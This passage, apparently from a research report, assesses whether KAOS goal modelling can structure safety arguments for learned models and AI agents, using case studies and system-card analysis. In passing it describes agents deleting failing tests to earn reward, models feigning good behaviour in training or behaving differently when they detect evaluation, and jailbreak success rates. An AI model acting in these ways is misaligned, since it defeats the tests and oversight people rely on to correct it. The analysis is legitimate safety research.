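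The context of use can change the whole analysis. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on the force it applies to frail people who move unpredictably, while in a factory the most important control may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance staff approach. McDermid and colleagues report that even an electric motor is difficult to analyse without a fixed use, because a car might have one for each wheel or one on the rear axle. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

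They also compare traditional safety targets, which may allow one dangerous failure in a million hours, with tests of AI models, in which tens of percent of attempts to get round the safeguards have succeeded. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what the model is connected to and who is using it. An upstream assessment lacks much of this information, which in KAOS terms belongs to D, the domain assumptions.

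Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, express the same difficulty in Zave and Jackson's notation. A learned system may meet its requirements under the expected assumptions, D, but fail under a different set, D′, that is also realistic:

D, S ⊨ R, but D′, S ⊭ R

One reply is to draw a separate graph for each use and let the graphs share their common parts. McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream testers could identify general kinds of deviation, which downstream analysts would then translate into specific hazards. For example, testers may find that a model performs worse when conditions differ from its training data. Analysts planning to move a self-driving car from France to Germany would then ask whether the road signs differ, and whether signs that look alike have the same meaning and size. KAOS allows a subgoal to have several parents, so one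 body of evidence about the model could support many applications.

However, the model's developer won't know most of those applications, and McDermid and colleagues consider manual analysis intractable at this scale and pace. Some dangers, such as stolen weights, also extend across every application. McDermid and colleagues compare these dangers with an aircraft engine that breaks apart and cuts power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. Graphs of downstream applications alone would therefore omit some of the risks that developers must assess under the European code.

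Dalrymple and colleagues offer another reply: include the uncertainty in the description of the world. If a proof shows that an AI system is safe according to that description, and the description is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, the system will meet its safety specification over n steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^n. This bound makes the strength of the guarantee explicit, but it falls quickly. With ε at 0.001, it is about 0.37 after 1,000 steps. An AI agent that works for days may take many more steps than that, and some of its own actions will create situations that the description doesn't cover.

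### A KAOS agent controls each leaf goal

Letier and van Lamsweerde show how a successful assignment works with the landing plane. Once they have accepted turning wheels as a sign that the plane is moving along the runway, they divide the task of enabling reverse thrust between two KAOS agents:

- WheelsTurning ⇔ WheelsPulseOn. The wheel sensor is responsible for an accurate signal.
- WheelsPulseOn ⇒ ○ReverseThrustEnabled. The autopilot is responsible for the response.

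An analyst could try the same tactic on an AI agent's conduct. The training team can't control what the agent does at a customer's company, but it does control the training signal. The two subgoals would be:

- ¬Authorised(a) ⇒ PenalisedInTraining(a)
- PenalisedInTraining(a) ⇒ ¬AgentActs(a)

Together they entail that the agent takes no unauthorised action. The training team could take responsibility for the first, at least for actions it can foresee. Nobody can take responsibility for the second, because no component makes it true in the way that the wheel sensor does for its signal. Training makes penalised actions less likely in the situations it covers, but the claim that they will also be absent in new situations is empirical. More testing can strengthen the evidence for that claim but cannot guarantee it.

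The worked graph instead made the learned model responsible for its conduct. The model controls its actions, so this assignment meets the controllability condition. But testers see only a sample of those actions, so they can't confirm that every action satisfies the goal.

The mismatch between KAOS and learned models arises because nobody can list the behaviours that a model's weights allow. *4D-ARE* (2026) instead attributes it to randomness, arguing that goal-oriented methods assume consistent behaviour while agents built on language models are probabilistic. But KAOS does not require consistent behaviour. Letier and van Lamsweerde's transition systems may allow several next states, and Cailliau and van Lamsweerde later added probabilities. An engineer can still list the possible outcomes of some random processes, such as the six outcomes of rolling a die.

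Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, raises a different objection to holding the model responsible. People produced its data, ranked its outputs, wrote its guiding principles and set the thresholds for its tests. Training then transforms what they contributed, sometimes into behaviour that none of them expected. A failure report that names only the model leaves these people out. KAOS uses "responsibility" more narrowly, to mean whose behaviour must satisfy the goal, not who should answer for a failure. A goal graph can still address part of the objection by linking the conduct goal to the teams that chose the data and the training signal, as the worked graph does.

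Defenders can also postpone the assignment. In the police project that *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems* describes, the team used a learned component's performance to help decide whether it could take on a goal, and could revise the goal if the results were poor. A developer can also give the final decision to a person. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) derives requirements for this kind of human oversight from gaps in responsibility. For instance, an assistant that reviews contracts must show its sources, its confidence and a short explanation for every change it suggests, and keep a log of its reasoning.

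If a lawyer accepts or rejects each change, the lawyer controls the wording of the contract, so the leaf goal has a suitable KAOS agent. But the graph now contains an expectation that the lawyer will check each change carefully. That may be reasonable for 20 changes, but not when an AI agent takes thousands of actions an hour.

### Safeguards fail independently

Suppose a developer has three safeguards against the same harm, and each fails 1% of the time. The chance that all three fail together depends heavily on whether they share a cause of failure. The table also shows the chance that all three work.

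| Relationship between the failures | All three fail | All three work |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.01³ = 0.000001 | 0.99³ = 0.970 |
| A tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats all three | 0.001 | 0.972 |
| All failures have the same cause | 0.01 | 0.99 |

All three safeguards fail together once in a million cases if their failures are independent, but once in a hundred if the failures have a single common cause, which is no better than having one safeguard. Even if only a tenth of the failures have a common cause, the joint failure rate is about 1,000 times higher than under independence.

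In an AND-refinement, where the parent goal needs all three subgoals, a common cause instead raises the probability of meeting the parent goal, from 0.970 to as much as 0.99, because the failures occur in the same cases rather than in separate ones. Multiplying the probabilities, which Proposition 2 doesn't justify, therefore gives a slightly pessimistic answer. With redundancy, however, the same mistake can make a developer far too confident.

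*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines how far this applies to seven methods for making AI systems safe, comparing them with seven general conditions under which a method might fail. Learning from human ratings, learning from an AI system's ratings, and using a weaker system to supervise a stronger one take few extra resources to add to current training. These three methods could all fail under five of the seven conditions, including when a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model generalises from its safety training in a dangerous way. The analysis, which Dung and Mai call exploratory, shows which methods could fail for the same reason but doesn't estimate how often they would.

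Singhal describes one set of weights as a single point of failure, because a flaw in the weights affects every copy of the model. McDermid and colleagues have the same worry about using one AI system to assure the safety of another, and think the two are prone to fail together unless they are different models with different training data.

KAOS can represent such a cause once someone has identified it. Cailliau's second calculation method counts a common obstacle only once, so the analyst can attach the obstacle "both models learned from the same flawed data" to each safeguard and see its effect on the total. A developer can also choose safeguards with different weaknesses. Dung and Mai suggest combining debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, with direct changes to a model's internal representations. They think only dangerous generalisation would threaten both. File permissions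 and a trained monitor differ even more, because the permissions don't depend on what any model has learned.

Repairs are also harder to isolate in a learned model. Engineers can correct an ambulance's navigation device without affecting the fax machine at the station, but an AI agent's habit of leaving tests unaltered and its refusal to help with weapons depend on the same weights. When the training team changes those weights to correct one behaviour, its evidence about the other comes from an earlier version of the model. The goal graph shows two separate leaf goals, but a repair to one may disturb the other, and experiments are needed to find out how often this happens. A careful team would add the shared weights to the graph and re-evaluate every leaf goal that depends on them.

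### Analysts can list the obstacles

Van Lamsweerde and Letier's method derives obstacles from domain properties. For an ambulance service, crews can supply these from experience, but hardly anyone knows comparable facts about learned models. An analyst can name the obstacle "the agent takes an unauthorised action within its permissions", but little is established about what must be true inside a model for it to avoid such actions. The obstacle tree may therefore stop one level below its root.

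Almohammadi, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Regret Dominates Surprise*, illustrate the danger with a patient-monitoring AI agent that mistakes a rare but harmless irregular heartbeat for cardiac arrest and gives a high-voltage shock without asking anyone. They argue that current goal-oriented methods can manage known obstacles but offer no systematic way to judge decisions when knowledge is missing.

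Almohammadi and colleagues' remedy starts from the same obstacle analysis. While the system runs, a monitor raises a "surprise" signal if an observation differs by more than a set margin from every outcome in the goal graph. If surprises recur, the analysts extend the list of obstacles. A broken sensor may produce no surprises, so they add a second measure of risk, based on how often users delay, refuse or abandon what the agent asks of them. If this measure exceeds a limit set during design, a person takes over from the agent.

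Bennaceur and colleagues reach a similar answer through testing. They generate realistic scenarios in simulation, treat each failure as evidence of an obstacle, and then revise the system, the requirement or the stated assumptions. They claim to search systematically through the conditions that someone has made explicit, not to find every possible failure. This is a sensible way to improve a braking system in a simulator, but it is poorly suited to harms on the scale that SB 53 covers if a disaster is the first evidence of an obstacle.

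KAOS is better suited than other safety methods to hazards that arise when none of a system's functions has failed. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2020), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for Superintelligence Safety*, warn that an AI system could create such hazards and that functional safety standards, which concentrate on failures, won't be enough. A KAOS obstacle doesn't have to involve a broken component, so analysts could include an agent that works exactly as trained and still does harm, provided they think of that case.

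### Measuring a goal doesn't change it

Monitoring in KAOS relies on the success rate meaning the same thing after people start to watch it. Dalrymple and colleagues explain why this may not hold in AI training. Harm is hard to measure, so developers use a proxy that normally correlates with harm or its absence. Once a system optimises the proxy, it can stop being a reliable sign of whether harm is present, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

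Suppose a programming agent is rewarded when all tests pass at the end of a task, and it deletes the failing test in ten of every 10,000 attempts. On an easy task, 5,000 of the 10,000 attempts succeed honestly, so 99.8% of the rewarded attempts are genuine. On a hard task, only one attempt succeeds honestly, so ten of the 11 rewarded attempts are deletions. Training makes rewarded behaviour more common, so on hard tasks it would mainly teach the agent to delete tests, while anyone who watched only the pass rate would see steady progress.

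People also respond to measurement. An ambulance crew under pressure to meet the 14-minute target could report its arrival a little early. A learned model differs from the crew in degree, because training repeatedly adjusts the whole system towards the score and has no other purpose.

The usual defence is to keep the training signal separate from the evidence by reserving some tests that the training team never uses. The goal graph records this separation as a requirement. The reserved tests become weaker evidence each time a poor result leads to more training, because the developer keeps whichever version happens to pass.

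Dalrymple and colleagues recommend safety specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimising further. A behavioural goal in KAOS can be satisfied completely, but many soft goals can't, since a system can always be a little more helpful or a little less harmful. Soft goals are useful for vague aims such as avoiding harm, but they are riskier as training targets.

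### What an unfinished graph can still do

KAOS may still be useful for learned models, even though they do not meet its assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue, in defence of their own approach, that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that an explicit description at least makes those beliefs visible. The same argument can be made for KAOS. A developer that draws no goal graph still relies on the hypothesis that its model will act in use as it did in tests. A goal graph states that hypothesis and shows which legal duty depends on it, so an official can ask what evidence supports it.

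It can also help a developer decide where to focus its effort. If four well-tested security measures support one branch and a single untested assumption supports another, a fifth security measure would do little to strengthen the overall argument. Reviewers could miss this in a long list of safeguards, especially if most of the safeguards have good test results.

Accepting this defence means giving up van Lamsweerde's aim of having analysts prove that their requirements are enough to meet the goals. An unfinished graph only lists what remains unproved, and the list omits any assumption that nobody noticed. The developer, who draws the graph, can also label a weak link "measured" based on a few easy tests.

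McDermid and colleagues favour a procedure that would make such labels harder to abuse. The developer presents its safety case, a separate team presents a "risk case" against it, and the regulator hears both. With a goal graph, the opposing team could name the exact link it disputes, and the developer would have to defend that link with evidence.

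## Case reports and simulations: KAOS applied to systems with learned components

A developer that has to defend a link in its goal graph needs evidence from practice, but there is little so far. In 2026, three teams published work applying KAOS to a tool for police investigators, an emergency braking system in a driving simulator, and a mechanism that decides when an AI agent should hand over to a person.

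### Assigning goals to classifiers

Investigators of online child sexual abuse at a British law enforcement agency have more chat logs and forum posts than they can read. *Data-Dependent Goal Modeling for ML-Enabled Law Enforcement Systems*, published in January 2026 by Dalal Alrajeh and colleagues, describes how they used KAOS to design a system that helps identify suspects. The collaboration began in late 2020. The team knew the method well because Alrajeh had earlier worked with van Lamsweerde on revising goal graphs automatically.

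The team interviewed 11 investigators. Security rules ruled out transcripts, so two researchers worked separately from summary notes and wrote down the goals they found. They agreed on 429 goals and had to discuss another 474. Their agreement was only moderate for the first three interviews, and it improved once they had settled on terminology. After removing duplicates, the team narrowed the list in stages:

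| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Unique goals | 557 |
| Functional goals among them | 499 |
| Functional goals that became assumptions about the environment | 203 |
| Requirements within the scope of the prototype | 30 |
| Of these, assigned to learned models | 15 |
| Assigned to ordinary software | 13 |
| Assigned to investigators | 2 |

Strictly speaking, the last two are expectations. The 203 assumptions make up 41% of the functional goals. One of the system's assumptions is that investigators will report wrong predictions to it. Some said in interviews that they were happy to do so, but nobody has observed whether they will when busy.

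KAOS analysts normally work out the goals without asking what data exist. Alrajeh's team couldn't, because a classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, and without labels there was nothing to assign a goal to. The team therefore added an activity that KAOS lacks, data elicitation, which means finding data sources, judging their quality and labelling them. Psychologists and linguists labelled almost 200,000 examples from 339 cases. Their list of behavioural labels grew from 351 to 636, and whenever they merged or split labels they had to go back over earlier work. The goals used only 17% of the behavioural labels and 34% of the linguistic ones. The team concluded that, after an exploratory phase, people should label mainly what the goals need.

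The data also affected how far the team could refine a goal. Investigators spoke of preventing "high harm", which meant different things to different people. A very narrow definition left too few examples to train a classifier, while a broad one produced a mixed collection that the classifier couldn't learn accurately and that investigators found hard to trust.

In Letier and van Lamsweerde's theory, a KAOS agent either can or can't monitor a variable. A classifier directly monitors only text, from which it infers whether a feature of an offence is present. The text may contain no sign of the feature, or the classifier may fail to detect a sign that is there. Alrajeh's team therefore describes monitorability as conditional on the data and on what the classifier can learn.

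Operationalisation also changed, because an ordinary postcondition holds after every use of an operation, and nobody can promise that for a classifier. The team instead specified the form of the input and a function that returns the probability that the feature is present, and set minimum scores on labelled data. In its example, precision (the share of flagged passages that contain the feature) must be at least 0.75, and recall (the share of passages with the feature that the classifier flags) must be at least 0.85. The team prioritised recall because overlooking a suspect is worse than following a false lead, and it recorded this preference as a soft goal.

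The published results cover three features. They compare BERT, a language model that engineers can adapt to label text, with a program that learns logical rules from examples:

| Labelled examples | BERT: precision | BERT: recall | Rule learner: precision | Rule learner: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 957 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 664 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 72 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

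If the example thresholds applied to all three features, only BERT would pass on the first and only the rule learner would pass on the third. Neither would pass on the second, so the team would have to relabel the text in shorter passages, combine labels to get more examples, or assign the goal to ordinary software or a person. Every assignment to a learned model was therefore provisional until tests supported it.

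A perfect recall score is less impressive with only 72 labelled examples. If the team kept 14 of them for testing and the program found them all, the true rate of missed passages could still be as high as 19%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

When thresholds replace postconditions, the leaf goals also no longer guarantee their parent. If recognising a pattern of offending required five features, each with a recall of 0.85 and independent errors, the system would find all five only 44% of the time. Cailliau and van Lamsweerde's formulas can propagate such figures up a goal graph. Alrajeh's team published scores for individual classifiers but no estimate for the goals above them.

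The design relies on people to limit the damage from errors. Predictions are advisory, an investigator must approve any action, and a data protection officer must approve each dataset before training. These are expectations too, but the graph at least shows who has to meet them.

The project is limited evidence for KAOS because the people who applied the method also judged it, no second team designed the same system without it, and the paper contains no results from live investigations. The team presents its work as an experience report. The project does provide a usable model of what a "measured" link should contain: a labelled dataset, a minimum score and a rule for what happens if the score is too low.

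### Deriving obstacles from failures

The police team tested its classifiers to find out what they could do. Bennaceur and colleagues go further. Their framework, REAL, uses test failures as the main source of obstacles. Their June 2026 paper applies it to a simulated car with two components. A learned detector, the small version of the widely used image model YOLOv5, looks for pedestrians. An ordinary program brakes when the detector is confident enough that it has found one.

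A search program combines types of pedestrian, surroundings and behaviour into scenarios, favouring those that lead to collisions, late braking or unnecessary braking. A failure counts only if the scenario is realistic and within the car's intended conditions of use. Bennaceur and colleagues counted failures in 50% fog, for example, but treated extreme fog as outside those conditions.

The original detector consistently missed children. It usually recognised adults, but sometimes failed at short distances or when their clothing was bright. The team grouped the failures into three obstacles, namely small pedestrians, poor contrast with the background and poor visibility, and then tried several repairs:

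| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector | Its accuracy score rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but the car still braked late at short distances |
| Further training on 1,000 labelled examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in normal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Further training with 50 labelled failures | The detector's confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures continued |
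| A fail-safe that brakes gently at 30% confidence and fully above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8%, without retraining |

Bennaceur and colleagues blame the larger detector's late braking on its processing time, which rose from 5.62 to 7.22 milliseconds per image. That explanation seems incomplete, because a car at 50 km/h travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds. Either the delay built up elsewhere or the late braking had another cause. Engineers who record the obstacle as "the detector is too slow" could therefore work on the wrong component.

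The fail-safe is the most interesting repair from a KAOS perspective because it leaves the learned component unchanged. It makes the braking program responsible for handling doubtful detections, and an engineer can read and check that program's thresholds. In the worked graph, a platform team made a similar change when it made test files read-only instead of relying on the AI agent to leave them intact. The fail-safe probably causes more unnecessary braking. An intermediate version with adjusted detection thresholds had that problem, but no corresponding rate is reported for the fail-safe.

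All these figures come from only five to 25 runs per configuration. The 8% is two collisions in 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate from 1% to 26%. The initial fog experiment used only five runs for each type of pedestrian, and even five successes out of five would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. A drop from 100% to 0% is too large to be chance, but the remaining risk could be far higher than anyone would accept on a road.

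It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the goal graph. An engineer without one could have noticed that the detector missed children and collected more pictures of them. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate the framework's effect or compare it with another process. The graph did connect each failure to a requirement or assumption and put repairs to the data, the detector and the controller side by side.

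The framework also allows repair by revising the requirement or the domain assumptions. Suppose the car fails in dense fog, and the analysts respond by assuming that nobody drives it in dense fog. The argument D, S ⊨ R becomes valid again, but driving is no safer unless someone takes responsibility for keeping the car off the road in those conditions. Bennaceur and colleagues want stakeholders to make such decisions, but none took part in the evaluation.

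The cycle of testing and repair may not converge either. A change to the detector can cause a new failure in the controller, and a revised requirement can bring new scenarios into scope. A developer could repeat the cycle indefinitely and improve the system each time, but the method has no criterion for when the system is safe enough. Engineers would have a stopping rule if they set a required degree of satisfaction in advance and measured the system against it on scenarios they hadn't used for repairs.

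### Deciding when an AI agent should stop

Almohammadi and colleagues are the only one of the three teams to deal with AI agents. Their gate uses the signals of surprise and user resistance described earlier to choose between the countermeasures in a KAOS graph. The second signal feeds a regret index:

index = min(1, P(n) × S / T)

P(n) is 0.1 × e^(0.15n), where n is the number of recent prompts from the agent, so it grows faster as the agent keeps prompting. S increases when people respond slowly, refuse or give up. T, the user's trust, starts at 1 and falls as the index accumulates. By default, the agent continues normally while the index is below 0.6 and there is no surprise. At 0.6 it switches to protective measures, and at a higher critical level (0.8 in some of the experiments) it hands over to a person.

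In one example, a care-home resident takes 15 seconds to acknowledge a reminder instead of the expected five. This delay, together with a few refusals and abandoned tasks, gives an S of 1.58. The index is 0.27 after two unanswered prompts with trust at 0.8, and rises to 0.56, just short of the threshold, after five prompts with trust at 0.6.

The team first tested the gate on synthetic data in 100 simulated runs of 100 steps each. With the surprise sensor frozen, the full gate had no silent failures, while a version that relied only on surprise failed in 96% of runs. The full gate intervened after an average of 4.1 steps, compared with 72 for the surprise-only version.

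These results are less informative than they look. A gate that depends on a sensor will do badly when the experimenters freeze that sensor. The simulated users also follow the team's assumptions about how people lose patience, so the experiment can confirm that the equations behave as intended but can't show that a high index signals real danger. Almohammadi and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their measure of false alarms, which compares alarms with the index's own threshold instead of with whether the action was safe.

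The harder test used recorded runs from *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark that measures whether AI agents are willing and able to carry out harmful tasks through several tool calls. The team applied the gate to the records afterwards and counted how many tasks the model or the gate would have blocked:

| Model | Blocked before the gate | Blocked after the gate | Grading method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.5% | 100.0% | Tool calls |
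| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.1% | 90.9% | Tool calls |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.8% | 7.4% | Keywords |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.6% | Keywords |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.6% | 0.0% | Keywords |
| Nemotron-Ultra-550B | 0.0% | 0.0% | Keywords |
| Hermes-405B | 0.0% | 0.0% | Keywords |

The gate made a meaningful difference to only two of the seven models. Almohammadi and colleagues infer that it strengthens models that already refuse most harmful tasks but can't replace safety training in the others. However, the last column shows that the two models that improved are also the only two that the team's table marks as graded by their tool calls. For the rest, the team sent the task as an ordinary chat message and searched the reply for phrases such as "I refuse". A model that replied that it lacked the necessary tools counted as having complied. The near-zero scores may therefore come partly from the grading,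 and the experiment can't separate this explanation from the team's.

The fall in Llama-3.2-3B's score is another reason for caution. A gate that can only block more of the actions in a recorded run shouldn't reduce the number of blocked tasks, so changes of this size are probably noise.

The number of scenarios is also uncertain. Almohammadi and colleagues describe 44 harmful behaviours in four variants each, which makes 176, but they give the total as 208. The comparison between models appears to mix two sets of tasks, one of each size. Claude Haiku 4.5's results for the eight categories of harm fit 208 scenarios, as does its reported gain of 14 blocked tasks. The 95.5% for GPT-OSS-120B corresponds to 168 out of 176, and no whole number out of 208 gives that percentage. The non-zero figures for Gemma and the two Llama models also fit only 176.

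The recorded runs had no users whose slow replies could count towards the index, so the team substituted a severity weight for each category of harm, such as 9.5 for cybercrime and 6 for fraud. If nobody refuses or abandons anything, the index reaches 0.6 at the second tool call for cybercrime and the fifth for fraud. In effect, the gate limits the number of actions, with a lower limit for worse categories. A real attacker wouldn't label the task as cybercrime in advance, so another system would first have to recognise it. The test also contained no harmless tasks, so it didn't measure how often such a limit would interrupt legitimate work.

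Almohammadi and colleagues present the gate as filling two gaps that the police project had found in KAOS. They call the first "probabilistic responsibility assignment", but in the finding they cite, Alrajeh's team reported that its assignments were provisional and that it revised them when a classifier performed badly. A gate that selects a countermeasure while an agent is running doesn't help engineers decide, before release, whether a learned model should have the task. They name the second gap, conditional monitorability, correctly. But engineers can't tell from records of impatient users whether a classifier can recognise a feature in a text, so the gate doesn't fill that gap either.

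### How much industry uses KAOS

Researchers led all three projects, so they don't show whether engineers at an AI company would adopt the method. Most of the evidence on adoption concerns ordinary software.

The strongest case for KAOS comes from its principal developer, van Lamsweerde. In a 2004 keynote, also titled *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, he reports that a spin-off from the University of Louvain had used the method in about 20 industrial projects. The projects included air traffic control, drug dispatching, steel production and a newspaper's office system. In seven of them, the graphs contained between 56 and 640 goals. A medium-sized project took three to eight person-months, with one or two consultants working for two to five months.

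According to van Lamsweerde, most customers found the resulting documents far better than any they had seen, and managers paid close attention to the alternatives in the graph. Most projects used no formal analysis. Several had trouble with goals that a system could meet only some of the time, as is normal for a learned component. Probabilistic methods for handling such goals came later.

This evidence shows that trained consultants can use KAOS on real projects at moderate cost. But it comes from people with an interest in the method's success, and the keynote doesn't compare these projects with similar ones that used another method.

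Independent evidence is less encouraging. *Goal-oriented requirements engineering: an extended systematic mapping study* (Horkoff, Aydemir and colleagues, 2019) classified the 246 most cited papers in the field. KAOS was the framework in 12.6% of them, slightly behind its main rival, i*. About 53% of the papers contained a case study but only 7% a controlled experiment, and 91% proposed something new. Another 52 named frameworks appeared in one paper each. These figures describe what researchers publish, so they don't show how much industry uses a method.

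Mavin and colleagues examined the same 246 papers in 2017 to see how far the research had involved practitioners. According to Chuniversiteit's summary, *Does goal-oriented requirements engineering achieve its goal?*, 120 of the papers described case studies, and 83.3% of these took place in artificial conditions, which leaves about 20 from real projects. Mavin and colleagues also sent a questionnaire to 46 practitioners they knew. Many thought in terms of goals, but few used the formal methods, even though about two-thirds had heard of them. Those with experience of formal methods saw benefits but worried about the extra work and whether the methods would scale to large systems. Others saw no need for them. Because the sample was drawn from personal contacts, the survey can't show how common these views are, though such contacts may know more about the research than most engineers do.

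*Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018), a larger survey based on two rounds of questionnaires to practitioners in several countries, similarly concludes that they rarely use formal or semi-formal goal models. It leaves open whether the methods are at fault or practitioners don't know enough about them.

*How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) reviews 126 studies published up to July 2023. Among the most common difficulties it found were writing specifications, explaining how systems behave, and bridging the gap between machine learning engineers and users. This suggests a need for something like KAOS, but the review covers published research and doesn't measure how many companies use goal graphs.

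Eight person-months would be a small expense for a large AI developer, but maintaining the goal graph is likely to be harder. A consultant could deliver a requirements document for a newspaper's office system and leave, whereas the police team had to revise its goals, labels and assignments whenever new test results came in. A developer that retrains its models every few months would need people to maintain the graph permanently, and past surveys give little reason to expect engineers to do this unless a regulator or their own management asks.

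### From narrow components to general-purpose models

The police classifiers and the pedestrian detector each have one task with an answer that people can check, such as whether a passage contains a certain feature or whether a child is in the road. Testers can label the right answers in advance, so recall and collision rates have a clear meaning. To score an AI agent's conduct in the same way, someone has to decide whether each action was authorised, which depends on what the user wanted. Even the two police researchers, reading the same interview notes, reached only moderate agreement at first about the investigators' goals.

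The braking team could also describe its domain with a short list of factors, such as size, distance, direction, clothing and weather. An equivalent list for a general-purpose model would have to cover anything users might type and every tool someone might connect. Bennaceur and colleagues leave language models to future work.

The same test score is weaker evidence about an AI agent than about a narrow component such as a pedestrian detector. The detector cannot recognise an evaluation and change its behaviour, so the main worry is whether simulated children look enough like real ones. A capable language model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

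When a goal proved too difficult for any classifier, the police team could assign it to an investigator or leave it out of the prototype. A developer under the European code can't drop its duty to keep systemic risks acceptable, but it can withhold a permission from the agent, keep a person in charge of certain decisions or delay the release. Each of these makes the product less useful.

Because of these differences, the three teams' problems are likely to carry over to general-purpose models, but it would take new evidence to show that their successes do too. Provisional assignment is perhaps the easiest practice to transfer, since it doesn't require anyone to predict what a model has learned. The worked graph already required a completed test before an AI agent received a new tool, and thresholds like the police team's would add a minimum score. Higher stakes would require more tests. For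 a limit of one unauthorised payment in 10,000, the agent would have to complete about 30,000 test payments with none unauthorised.

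## Document studies: whether published safety claims trace back to requirements

Developers of general-purpose models already publish a lot about how they test and protect their models. A system card describes a model, its risks and the measures against them. Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, and Anthropic argues in its risk reports that the danger from its models is low. If these documents contained the links of a goal graph, an outsider could trace each test result up to the goals it supports. Researchers who looked for such links had to reconstruct many of them.

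### Requirements behind the GPT-5 system card

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5 in August 2025. The card runs to about 60 pages and contains many test results but no list of requirements. In 2026, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, worked out which requirements OpenAI had left implicit:

1. Two annotators, one with experience in AI safety and the other in machine learning, marked every claim in the card. They counted any statement that the system had or lacked a capability, or that OpenAI had reduced a threat.
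2. A specialist in requirements and safety-critical systems helped them to agree on a final list. Their meetings took about ten hours over three weeks.
3. The annotators wrote down the requirement behind each claim. With the specialist, they merged similar requirements and settled the meaning of vague words, using OpenAI's definition if there was one and an outside source if not.
4. They classified each requirement by the type of risk it addressed.

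In KAOS terms, they asked WHY of every claim. They found 74 claims and 22 requirements, including these six:

| Requirement, in short | Claims that support it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no chemical or biological capability, and no more than earlier models | 29 | It has far more support than any other requirement |
| At least as much resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) as earlier models | 11 | It sets no absolute level |
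| As much capability for self-improvement as possible within a defined scope | 10 | It appears to reverse OpenAI's aim |
| Fewer false statements than earlier models | 4 | It sets no absolute level |
| Continuing research into signs of emotional dependency or distress in users | 3 | The card contains no evidence for it |
| Fairness | 1 | OpenAI doesn't define the word |

The 29 claims about chemical and biological capability make up 39% of the total, and 23 of them support no other requirement. Ten of the 22 requirements have five claims or fewer. Some imbalance is reasonable, because a biological weapon could kill far more people than a biased answer, and the number of claims is a poor measure of their strength. But a reader who judges the card by its length could easily miss how few claims support some requirements.

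Nine of the 22 requirements compare GPT-5 with earlier models. Suppose attackers get past one model's safeguards in 40% of attempts and past its successor's in 39%. The successor would meet such a requirement, but few people would call it secure. To conclude that the risk is acceptable, an analyst would also have to assume that the earlier model was safe enough. Even that might not be sufficient, because a more capable model can do more damage each time its safeguards fail.

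A requirement that each model be "similar" to the previous one can also let failure rates rise substantially over many releases. If it allows an increase of one percentage point per release, ten releases in a row could pass while the failure rate rises from 5% to 15%.

The requirement on emotional dependency commits OpenAI to research, so nothing the model does could violate it. Khuu and colleagues found no evidence in the card that directly supports it. Later that month, a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged a 16-year-old to take his own life. The events predated GPT-5, but they illustrate why testers might want a requirement for how a model should respond to someone in distress.

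Many claims support several requirements. Seven claims each support the same eight requirements, which cover topics as different as jailbreaks, disallowed content and personal information. Khuu and colleagues calculate that changing one claim could affect up to ten requirements. A goal graph would show these shared links, whereas readers of a long prose document have to find them themselves.

The card is also little help in tracing requirements down to training. Only two of the 22 requirements concern the data that OpenAI collected before training, and 19 concern the finished system. An engineer on the data team in the worked graph would find little in the card that relates to their work.

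Some of the reconstructed requirements are doubtful. One is to maximise self-improvement, which is hard to explain because OpenAI tracks self-improvement as a danger. The requirement on chemical and biological capability is also questionable, because OpenAI had, as a precaution, treated its GPT-5 reasoning model as highly capable in this area and relied on safeguards to limit the risk. Khuu and colleagues link each claim to the original text, which lets others check their reading, but they don't report how often the two annotators agreed before discussion, and a different team might well have produced a different list.

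They also studied only one card, though they consider their findings consistent with their earlier, preliminary analysis of cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI may have a better list of requirements that it doesn't publish, in which case its engineers could trace the card's safety claims back to requirements even though outsiders can't.

### What a justification diagram adds

Khuu and colleagues used justification diagrams to show how evidence supports a requirement. Thomas Polacsek introduced these diagrams in 2016. They derive from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, which separates the evidence for a conclusion from the reason to think the evidence supports it. A diagram contains evidence, strategies that use it, and the conclusions that the strategies support. In a larger diagram, one conclusion can help support another.

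The diagram for fairness has one box each for evidence, strategy and conclusion. The evidence is GPT-5's result on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for social bias. This result supports the strategy of measuring bias with benchmarks, which supports the conclusion that GPT-5 is fair. If OpenAI had published no result, the strategy would have no support, and the conclusion would not follow.

OpenAI did publish a result, so the diagram is complete, but the argument remains weak. Khuu and colleagues cite research showing that BBQ needed additional questions to cover social biases specific to Korea. A KAOS analyst would have to ask whether the BBQ score and the known domain properties together guarantee fairness. They clearly don't, and nobody could attempt the proof without first defining fairness. The diagram can therefore reveal missing evidence, but a reader still has to judge whether the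 evidence is enough.

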